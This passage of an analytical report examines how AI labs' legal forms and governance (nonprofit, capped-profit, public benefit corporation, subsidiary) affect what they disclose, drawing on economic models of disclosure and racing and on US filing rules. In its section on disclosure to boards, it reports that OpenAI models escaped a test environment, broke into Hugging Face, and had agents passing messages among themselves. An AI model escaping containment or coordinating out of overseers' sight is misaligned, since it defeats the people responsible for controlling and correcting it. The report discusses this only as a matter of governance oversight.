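# How the legal form and governance of AI labs affect what they disclose and say about their systems

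## The legal forms of AI labs and the kinds of disclosure

AI labs are organisations that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the well-known ones are companies, though a few began as nonprofits and at least one still is. A lab's legal form is the type of legal entity its founders choose. It determines who may take money out of the organisation, and to some extent who runs it and in whose interest.

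Several labs have chosen unusual legal forms, saying they did so to keep profit from overriding the public interest. If these forms work, they should affect disclosure, among other things. Disclosure means releasing information that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, such as what data went into a lab's models or how the models did in internal hazard tests, whether the lab chooses to release it or the law requires it.

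It is hard to establish whether a lab's legal form affects what it discloses. There are few labs, several changed form while they were also growing richer and gaining competitors, and labs chose their own forms. Founders who set up a nonprofit may have been more open to begin with, so a difference in disclosure could be a selection effect, caused by who chose the form rather than by the form itself.

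### The forms

The legal forms differ in who may receive the profits, who appoints the board of directors (the people who hire and fire the chief executive), and to whom the directors owe their duties.

In an ordinary company, shareholders receive the profits, elect the directors and are, roughly, the people whose interests the directors must serve. Each share usually carries one vote, though founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The directors' duty constrains them most when somebody offers to buy the company. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* explains the Revlon doctrine, a rule from a 1986 Delaware case under which the board of a listed company must, in certain conditions, sell to the highest bidder. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley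 law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer from Elon Musk, even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

An ordinary company may be listed, meaning anyone can buy its shares on an exchange, or private. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI labs on safety, recorded Google and Meta as listed for-profit companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is private, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept more than two-thirds of it after the fundraising covered in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relayed a press report, which Reuters could not verify, that most outside investors in an earlier round got no votes and that the exception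 was a Chinese state fund. Ownership of the French lab Mistral is more spread out. Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA* puts the three founders' combined share at about 35.5%, and the €3 billion in funding announced in Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* will have reduced it.

A subsidiary is a company that another company owns. Its profits go to the parent, which picks its directors, and they run it for the parent's benefit. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Google. Elon Musk's lab xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceXAI Drops New Logo*. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. Outsiders learn about a subsidiary lab partly through news of its parent.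 When SpaceX filed to go public, the $6.36 billion that its AI business lost in 2025 appeared beside figures for rockets and satellite internet, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *SpaceX IPO filing shows $4.3B quarterly loss, Musk’s grip on voting power*.

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn a surplus but may not distribute it, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. Its founding documents determine who picks the board, and directors often choose their own successors. Directors owe duties to the organisation and its stated mission, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce those duties.

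The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has this form. It has no owners, but it still depends on funders. Its main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to costly research on frontier models, and The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links that preference to the departure of senior researchers. Ai2 has also accepted money from a competitor, Google, which gave it about $5 million in November 2026 to turn a Google weather model into an open-source climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

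OpenAI largely invented the capped-profit company. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and decided that donations would never cover the cost of training frontier models. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes the form it adopted in 2019. Investors could receive profits up to a fixed multiple of their investment, anything above that went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit kept control. The operating agreement put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

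OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was loose. It was originally 100 times the investment, so somebody who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The law professor Michael Dorff told Engadget that he found it hard to believe such a limit would deter investors. According to a 2023 press report, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. The Future of Life Institute complained that OpenAI was not transparent about the cap's size.

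A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Maryland passed the first law for such companies in 2010, and Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, later passed its own. Shareholders receive the profits, with no cap, and elect the board unless the company's documents provide otherwise. The directors have a different duty from those of an ordinary for-profit company. Under the Delaware wording that Frazier quotes, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.

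It is doubtful that this binds anyone tightly. The law professor Jens Dammann told Engadget that a company with a very broad purpose can defend every decision it makes, and benefiting humanity is about as broad as a purpose can be. There are also few listed PBCs, and apart from Anthropic they are fairly small; Boston 25 News names the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Dorff thought the private documents matter more than the statute, because they can give the public purpose strong protection or hardly any.

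OpenAI and Anthropic have both used such documents to place another body above the PBC. Since October 2025, that body at OpenAI has been the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Profits go to the shareholders, including the Foundation. The directors balance interests as in any PBC, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on that exception. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, treats it as the most important term of the deal.

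Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put a trust in the same position. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. Shareholders elect the other directors, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes in those elections, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Profits belong to the holders of ordinary shares, and the directors have the usual duty to balance three sets of interests.

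### The labs in December 2026

OpenAI may not stay private for long. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that in June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a listing.

| Lab | Legal form | Who controls it | Listing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Private; has filed for a listing | OpenAI; O'Brien |
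| Anthropic | PBC with a trust above it | Long-Term Benefit Trust (board majority); co-founders (50.1% of most other votes) | Listed since November 2026 | The Standard; Bloomberg |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary company | Google and its parent, Alphabet | Through its parent | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | Elon Musk (85.1% of SpaceX votes before its listing) | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 | Avcioglu; Asianet Newsable |
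| Meta | Ordinary company | Shareholders, with extra votes for Mark Zuckerberg | Listed | Future of Life Institute |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | No majority owner; founders held about 35.5% before the latest round | Private | Clubic; Mistral AI |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | Liang Wenfeng (67.4% stake) | Private; possible listing in 2027 | Bloomberg |
| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Its own board; a foundation is the main funder | No shares to list | Bishop; The Decoder |

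The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta rest on older evidence than the others, but the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition of the same index left both unchanged. That edition adds two more Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, as for-profit companies. Ordinary companies therefore outnumber the rest, and each unusual form has one or two examples.

A lab's legal form can also be hard for outsiders to determine. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, in May 2024, but was still describing itself as one in court a year later.

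### Legal form and governance

Governance means who can appoint, remove and overrule a lab's leaders, whatever its legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, but their boards answer to different people.

An Anthropic director in one of the trust's seats has to satisfy trustees who have no financial stake in the share price, because the special share they vote carries no economic rights, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. An OpenAI director has to satisfy the Foundation, which has a large financial stake in the company. When the new structure took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the company and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raised the concern that the warrant would lead the Foundation to favor speed where the public might prefer caution.

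The two boards at OpenAI also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that only one Foundation director, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. Most OpenAI directors therefore answer to a board made up largely of themselves. Shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. At Anthropic, the trust generally holds the power to remove the trust's directors.

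Outsiders cannot check all of this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public in early October 2026, shortly before the listing. The author inferred that any mechanism for dissolving the trust had to be in that agreement.

Ordinary companies vary just as much. Musk can outvote every other SpaceX shareholder combined, while Mistral's founders need the support of other shareholders. Governance can also stay fairly constant while the legal form changes. The same nonprofit held ultimate control of OpenAI's business both as a capped-profit company and as a PBC, although its powers shrank. Comparing labs by legal form alone is therefore risky. If PBCs turned out to publish more than ordinary companies, the cause might be the balancing duty in their charters, or it might be that a few founders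 with firm control happened to like publishing.

### What a lab can disclose

System facts are what a model is and how its makers built it: architecture, size, training data, computing power, tested abilities and hazards. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, is an example of nearly full disclosure of these facts. Ai2 gave the size of the model, a research agent that searches for sources, as 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also released the model with its code, data and a technical report. Other labs publish only some of these items, so an observer can count what is missing.

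Framing, the choice of words, comparisons and emphasis with which a lab presents a capability, is harder to count. SpaceX's prospectus put its addressable market at $28.5 trillion and attributed $26.5 trillion of that to AI, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, The Standard reports. Both statements shape what readers believe about the systems without giving any facts about them. A lab can frame its systems well or badly regardless of how many facts it publishes.

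The remaining outcome is behaviour under competition, meaning whether a lab keeps disclosing when its rivals are close. A published training method may help a competitor, and economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test of a public benefit comes when it gets expensive. She was talking about safety guardrails, but the point also applies to disclosure, since a lab loses little by being open while nobody is close behind. Assessing this outcome requires comparing what the same lab disclosed when its rivals were far off and when they were near, because a single release cannot show a change.

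### To whom a lab discloses

AI labs' disclosures also differ in audience. The four audiences that matter are the public, regulators, investors and the lab's own board, and a lab can share information with one while withholding it from another.

The information a lab makes public sometimes has little to do with its AI systems. As a nonprofit, OpenAI has had to file public tax forms, which show that in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave $7.6 million in grants. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf cautioned in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that such forms give a poor picture of what OpenAI does and how far it serves its charitable mission.

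Regulators often see more than the public does, and see it earlier. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission at the start of June 2026, and OpenAI did the same a week later. Anthropic's public version followed in late October. O'Brien reported that OpenAI said of its own submission, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Senior OpenAI executives must also be available at least quarterly to meet the offices of the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often they meet or what they discuss.

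OpenAI has shown investors financial projections. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that outsiders needed those projections, along with the full terms of the warrant and the old profit caps, to tell whether the nonprofit had received a fair price for what it gave up.

The board is also an audience for a lab's disclosures, since most directors are part-time and depend on executives for information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, staff had noticed the models' agents passing messages to one another but had not understood what it meant. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

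Information can also reach the board without becoming public. The same committee has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. The requests became public when Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified about them in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The public still does not know which models they concerned or why the committee wanted them delayed.

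## What economic theory predicts

Most of the economic theory that bears on AI labs' disclosure concerns other organisations, such as charities, nursing homes and diamond sellers. Some explains why a founder would give up the right to take profits, and some explains when sellers reveal what they know about their product. A small literature on AI developers themselves treats them as teams in a race. These theories disagree on whether an unusual legal form should make a lab more open. The answer depends largely on what the people running the lab believe the effects of publishing are.

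### Nonprofits and trust

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation of nonprofits in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Some buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad never sees the food arrive. An owner who could keep the unspent money would have a reason to send less food, but a manager bound by the non-distribution constraint cannot keep the savings. Buyers who understand this will prefer the nonprofit.

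Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder chooses a legal form, then collects payment, and only then decides how good a product to deliver. No court can verify the quality. Cutting quality saves money but hurts the founder in other ways, such as a worse reputation or a guilty conscience. Let b be the dollar value the founder puts on avoiding that harm, per unit of quality. The owner of a for-profit firm raises quality until the next unit would cost more than b. The founder of a nonprofit can spend savings only inside the organisation, on nicer offices or shorter hours, and values a dollar of such perks at a fraction d of a dollar in cash. This founder therefore raises quality until the next unit would cost more than b/d. If d is one half, the nonprofit will spend up to twice as much on its last unit of quality.

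In this model, even an entirely selfish founder can benefit from giving up the right to take profits, because buyers foresee the higher quality that results and pay more for it.

Customers of an AI lab can judge how well a model writes code, but not how hard the lab looked for dangerous abilities or whether it left an embarrassing test out of its report. If candour is a kind of quality that outsiders cannot check, Glaeser and Shleifer's argument implies that a nonprofit should supply more of it. This stretches the argument, which was about products, not disclosure. The argument fits framing best, because exaggeration is hard to prove. It gives no clear prediction for facts that outsiders can check, and people who trust a nonprofit may even ask it for less proof.

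The promise is credible only if the ban on distributing profits is effective. If a founder can collect the money first and convert to a for-profit company later, buyers have no reason to trust the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made the promise fairly credible because it restricts the use of profits after a conversion, though they acknowledged some abuses.

High profits also make the nonprofit form less attractive. The more money an organisation could make, the more its founder gives up by taking perks instead of cash, so Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This suggests that nonprofit AI labs should be most common while the technology earns little, and that some will try to become for-profit once it earns a lot.

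The model also contains a selection effect, because under fairly general conditions founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose the nonprofit form. Researchers may also miss a difference that exists, because they often cannot measure quality that courts cannot verify. Glaeser and Shleifer used this to explain why some comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals had found no difference. Similarly, counting the facts that labs publish could miss the candour that the theory predicts.

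Glaeser and Shleifer also noted that the effect is stronger when directors cannot enjoy the perks or do not want them. Anthropic's trustees resemble such directors, although the company they oversee is allowed to distribute its profits. The OpenAI Foundation resembles them less because it has a large shareholding.

Legal scholars have criticized the contract-failure theory on several grounds. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, from the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that contract failure describes the position of donors and only confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. This matters for AI because a lab that began on donations may later depend on subscriptions. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It calls it a mistake to compare what a nonprofit manager gains from cheating with what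 a for-profit manager gains. This objection has some merit, because managers weigh their own gain from cheating against their own risk, and a smaller gain does not deter them if the risk is also small.

Besides the nonprofit form, Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation, competition and certification as ways to earn buyers' trust. Buyers trust for-profit diamond sellers partly because the Gemological Institute of America, itself a nonprofit, certifies the stones. By analogy, an independent body that tested AI models could make a lab's legal form less important.

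### Silence as bad news

Economic theories of disclosure start from the observation that buyers draw conclusions from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows how many are in each box. The seller may stay quiet or be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by hiding the number.

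Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customers again, the seller with the most to gain from misleading them. By this reasoning, a lab's legal form would not affect what it discloses, because every lab with anything good to report would report it out of self-interest, and outsiders would assume the worst about labs that reported nothing.

The result depends on statements being true, free to make and easy to check. A claim about a diamond's weight meets these conditions. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because nobody can settle what "best" means. Some facts about AI systems are as easy to check as a diamond's weight, such as the size of a model that anyone can download. Much of what labs announce about their models' abilities is closer to the doctor's claim, and Grossman's argument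 does not imply that such claims are accurate.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer is extremely skeptical, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom pointed out that this depends on a demanding condition, which is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". No outsider can verify that about an AI lab, because the lab may have run tests that it never mentions.

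In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's investigation of the product sometimes produces no clear result. A seller who learns that the product is good says so, and one who learns that it is bad keeps quiet. Buyers cannot tell that quiet seller from one who learned nothing, so they think somewhat better of the bad product than it deserves. A lab that publishes no result from a hazard test benefits in the same way, because outsiders cannot tell whether the result was alarming or nobody ran the test.

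Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favorable pieces. Suppose a lab has forty benchmark scores and its readers will look at five. It will show the best five, and a sensible reader will assume that the other thirty-five are no better than the worst one shown. The reader's estimate of the lab's results will be right on average, but the reader will still learn less than the lab knows. This model is the closest the disclosure literature comes to a theory of framing, and it applies to any organisation that wants to impress its readers, including nonprofits.

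### Proprietary cost and a worked example

*Discretionary Disclosure*, a 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, gives the best-known explanation of why firms do not disclose everything. It assumes that publishing carries a proprietary cost, so a silent firm may have bad news, or moderately good news that is not worth the cost of publishing. Because outsiders cannot tell which, they do not assume the worst, and silence hurts the firm less.

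A small example with hypothetical numbers shows how legal form could affect disclosure. Each lab has a model whose commercial value v, known only to the lab, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The lab can publish evidence of v at a proprietary cost c, which leaves it with v − c. If it stays silent, outsiders value it at the average v of all silent labs.

Suppose labs publish when v is above some threshold t. The silent labs then have values between 0 and t, so their average is t/2. A lab exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and silence:

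t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 30 the threshold is 60. Labs with models worth more than 60 publish, which is 40% of them.

Now let the people who run the lab care about something besides money. They put a weight w on the lab's financial value, where w = 1 stands for an ordinary profit motive and a lower w for a weaker one. They also believe that publishing does the public some good, b, which is negative if they think it does harm. A lab at the threshold now satisfies

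w(t − c) + b = w(t/2), so t = 2(c − b/w)

The term b/w has the same form as b/d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model because, in both models, someone who cares less about money gives relatively more weight to everything else. With c still at 30, the thresholds are as follows.

| What the lab believes about publishing | Threshold at w = 1 | Threshold at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the public (b = 10) | 40 | 20 |
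| It makes no difference (b = 0) | 60 | 60 |
| It harms the public (b = −10) | 80 | 100 |

In the middle row, where the lab has no view about the public effects of publishing, weakening the profit motive changes nothing, because the cost of publishing and the reward for it are both financial and w cancels out. In the other rows, a weaker profit motive gives the lab's existing beliefs more influence over whether it discloses. A lab that thinks publishing is good for the world goes from disclosing 60% of the time to 80%, while one that thinks publishing is harmful goes from 20% to 0%.

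A nonprofit that publishes very little may still be following its mission. Outsiders cannot tell from silence alone whether a lab is withholding information because disclosure would help its competitors or because it sincerely believes publication is dangerous. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023.

Openness is just as hard to interpret, because it can benefit a lab commercially. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publications build their reputations. A lab that wants the best people therefore has a self-interested reason to be open. If the advantage in hiring is worth 10, the net cost of publishing falls from 30 to 20 and the threshold from 60 to 40, the same threshold as for the public-spirited lab with w = 1. When Bostrom wrote,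 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, all ordinary companies, regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

Closer competition raises c, and each increase of 1 in c raises the threshold by 2, whatever the values of w and b. Suppose two labs both believe publishing helps the public, but one has w = 1 and the other has w = 0.5. If c rises from 30 to 45, the first lab's threshold rises from 40 to 70 and the second's from 20 to 50, so both disclose 30 percentage points less often. In this example, the lab with the weaker profit motive discloses more at every level of competition, but rising competition reduces its disclosure just as quickly. It stops disclosing altogether at c = 70, while the other lab stops at c = 60.

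Rivals can also affect a lab's disclosure more directly, through what they disclose themselves. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several parties who inform the same audience. Under some conditions, when the others reveal more, each party reveals less if disclosing is costly and more if concealing is costly. If this carries over to AI, one lab's openness could lead its rivals to disclose less, unless law or public opinion punishes secrecy.

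The example also assumes that outsiders know each lab's motives, which they need to know to interpret its silence. In practice, they often have to guess an AI lab's motives, and its legal form is one of the few clues.

### Races between labs

Whether publishing helps or harms the public is disputed, and the best-known argument for harm comes from models of races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

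A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters, and when it is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors derived formulas for the risk of disaster when teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these results.

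| What the teams know | Risk at e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first of these cases, ignorant teams take every precaution, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little to justify the danger. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. A leader well ahead can be safe without being overtaken, but one with a rival just behind has to cut precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut them. More teams make this worse, and going from two to five raises the 42% to 67%. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the 42% to 23%.

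In the second case, where capability counts for little and the teams are less hostile, more information is not always worse. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though total ignorance is still safest.

Teams in this model do not choose what to publish, so the model cannot predict which labs will disclose. It does give a lab a reason to believe that revealing its progress is harmful, which would make b negative in the worked example. The model is also very simple, with a single race in which the first team to finish determines the outcome and nobody can make an agreement. AI labs, in contrast, release systems every few months and can watch how the others behave.

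Legal form could affect the race by changing a lab's enmity (e), or how much it minds a rival's success. A lab that exists to benefit everybody should have less enmity, and would then take fewer risks. But a founder may set up a nonprofit out of distrust for the existing labs, and that nonprofit could have a higher e than a company that only wants market share.

The race also depends on a rather narrow kind of information, which is how far along each team is. Labs reveal this when they publish benchmark scores, but mostly not when they describe their safeguards. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals to be plausibly good in the long run, but thought openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition and leave no time for precautions that cause delay. A lab that accepts this view has a positive b for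 some disclosures and a negative b for others. If its profit motive is also weak, it should publish its hazard tests and safeguards freely while guarding its training methods. A single transparency score would average that openness and secrecy together.

Armstrong and his co-authors conceded that secrecy can interfere with building the trust labs need to reach any agreement, a drawback the racing model leaves out. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats responsible development as a problem of cooperation. Labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another to do the same, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by holding out while others cooperate.

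Disclosure fits this description quite well. A lab that publishes when its rivals don't bears the proprietary cost alone, while mutual disclosure about safeguards could reassure everyone that no lab is cutting corners. Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting false beliefs about AI development, including the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. If labs overestimate how reckless their rivals are, more information could slow a race down.

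### What nonprofits want besides profit

These predictions assume that a nonprofit has a weaker profit motive, which is less certain than it looks. The non-distribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying out profits to the people who control it, but they may still want a larger budget, better colleagues or more prestige, and they can pursue all of these by exaggerating what the lab's models can do. A lab that depends on grants has to impress its funders much as a company has to impress its investors. How a lab describes its systems may therefore depend less on its legal form than on how badly it needs money.

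A lab's behaviour also depends on where its money comes from. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, unrestricted gifts lead a nonprofit to behave better, because an organisation with plenty of perks has less reason to save on quality. The same gifts do not change a for-profit firm's quality. But donors give less as the organisation finds other income. Unlike donors, investors expect a return, and they can refuse to fund the next round if a return looks unlikely. A lab that needs billions of dollars from investors therefore has to pay attention to its financial value regardless of its charter, which moves its w in the worked example back toward 1.

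This changes the prediction about competition. Suppose that a lab with w = 0.5 and b = 10 faces closer rivals, which raises c from 30 to 45, and must also raise capital to keep up, which pushes w to 1. Its threshold rises from 20 to 70. If w had stayed at 0.5, the threshold would have risen only to 50. The need for capital can therefore make a public-spirited lab reduce disclosure faster than its competitors. It can also have the opposite effect on a lab that kept quiet because it thought publication dangerous, which might start publishing once investors wanted evidence of progress.

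The hybrid forms are harder to classify. A profit cap weakens the motive only when investors expect to reach it, and OpenAI's cap was far from being reached. The balancing duty in a public benefit corporation gives directors a legal basis for counting b but lets them decide how much weight to give it. A founder who controls an ordinary company may give b just as much weight. The theory is about the motives of whoever makes the decision, and legal form is only one influence on those motives.

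The table gives the predictions that follow for each outcome.

| Outcome | Non-distribution theory (Hansmann; Glaeser and Shleifer) | Disclosure theory (Grossman; Milgrom; Verrecchia), with the weight w added | Racing and cooperation theory (Armstrong and co-authors; Bostrom; Askell and co-authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System facts a lab reveals | Nonprofits report more carefully where outsiders cannot check. No clear difference where they can. | Labs publish strong results and withhold weak ones. A weaker profit motive means more disclosure if the lab thinks publishing helps the public, and less if it thinks publishing does harm. | Labs worried about a race publish safeguards and goals but withhold methods and perhaps capabilities. |
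| Framing of capabilities | Nonprofits exaggerate less, unless they need the publicity to raise money. | Labs of every form lead with their best results. | No clear prediction. |
| Disclosure when rivals are close | Nonprofits try to convert as potential profits grow, and trust in the form weakens. | All labs disclose less as proprietary cost rises. Public-spirited labs that also need outside capital retreat fastest. | Labs that fear a race hide their progress. Labs that trust their rivals keep sharing safety information. |

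## What each legal form obliges a lab to reveal

The theories above concern what labs choose to disclose. Some disclosure is compulsory, and in the United States what a lab must disclose depends heavily on its legal form. The duties tied to legal form cover money, ownership and purpose, and none specifically requires a lab to publish facts about its AI systems. Newer laws written for AI come closer to requiring this, and they apply to labs of every legal form.

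### Nonprofits

A tax-exempt nonprofit files a return, Form 990, with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The return gives its revenue, spending and grants, and lists its directors and their pay. Anyone may inspect and copy these returns and the organisation's application for tax exemption, according to the IRS's *Exempt organization public disclosure and availability requirements*. The law firm Adler & Colvin explains that the duty to supply copies covers the three most recent returns, and that a nonprofit can meet it by offering them as a free download.

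A nonprofit that refuses to release its returns or exemption application risks little. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* puts the penalty at $20 a day, with no maximum for the application and a maximum of $10,000 for each return, which a lab would reach after 500 days. An IRS training course also lists a $5,000 penalty for wilful refusal. According to the course, the IRS may let an organisation withhold trade secrets, patents and processes, so a lab that had described a training method in its application might still keep it from the public.

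OpenAI's tax filings contain very little about AI. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, reports revenue of $44,485. Its entry on ChatGPT describes a language model for dialogue that can answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, but gives nothing on the model's size, training data or test results. For 2024, ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page shows revenue of $691,000 and assets of $14.7 million. The business was in other entities by then. The OpenAI Foundation's 2024 return names a dozen related companies but gives no financial results for them, and its note on the cap on investors' profits does not state the cap.

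State attorneys general can find out more. The California Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising the state's charities, which must register and file annual financial reports. Under the rules in the office's *Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 Summary of Key Provisions* (2004), a charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more must have its accounts audited and make them available to the public within nine months of the end of the financial year. According to its returns, OpenAI's nonprofit passed that threshold in 2023, when it took in $5.4 million, but not in 2022 or 2024.

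State attorneys general can also investigate a charity or negotiate terms with it, as California's and Delaware's did with OpenAI, but what they learn does not automatically become public.

Delaware law lets the members of a nonprofit corporation inspect some of its records for a proper purpose. This right gives outsiders no access to OpenAI's records, because OpenAI's only members are its directors, who also elect the board.

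### The documents WIRED asked for

Line 19 of Form 990 has also misled people about what nonprofits must reveal. Line 18 covers the returns and applications that the law requires nonprofits to make available to the public, whereas Line 19 asks an organisation only to describe whether, and how, it made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available. The *Form 990 Series Public Disclosure Memo* (2022), a legal memo for nonprofits, warned that such questions could lead an organisation to disclose more than it needs to.

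For years, OpenAI offered in its tax returns to share its governing documents. The 2022 return reads "Documents available upon request." In late 2023, soon after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman as chief executive and then taken him back, the magazine WIRED requested the documents, which would have shown what powers the board had. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told WIRED that the policy had changed in 2022 and that OpenAI now followed industry practice in not distributing internal documents. WIRED reported in January 2024 that OpenAI supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations.

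The dates fit poorly with that explanation. OpenAI had requested an extension until November 15, 2023 to file its 2022 return. If it used most of the extension, it filed a return offering the documents to the public only weeks before it refused to give them to a reporter.

OpenAI's next return was consistent with the refusal. In its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Altman signed in November 2024, the answer to line 19 is "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The 2024 return has the same answer.

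OpenAI does not seem to have broken any disclosure rule by refusing, because line 19 does not require it to hand anything over. Officers sign the return under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false answer would be a separate matter, but nobody has shown that whoever completed the 2022 return knew of the new policy. Outsiders could still get the founding versions of the governing documents, which a nonprofit normally attaches to its exemption application, and anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware corporation's certificate of incorporation from the state. Neither source would include the bylaws in force when the board fired Altman.

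OpenAI's legal form was the same before and after this reversal, so it cannot explain why OpenAI withdrew the promise, but being a nonprofit did not prevent the withdrawal. Pressure from rivals, the growth of the business or new lawyers may have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from the filings which of these did.

### Public benefit corporations

A Delaware PBC has one disclosure duty that an ordinary company lacks. Under section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, it must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement has four parts:

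- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards it has adopted to measure progress;
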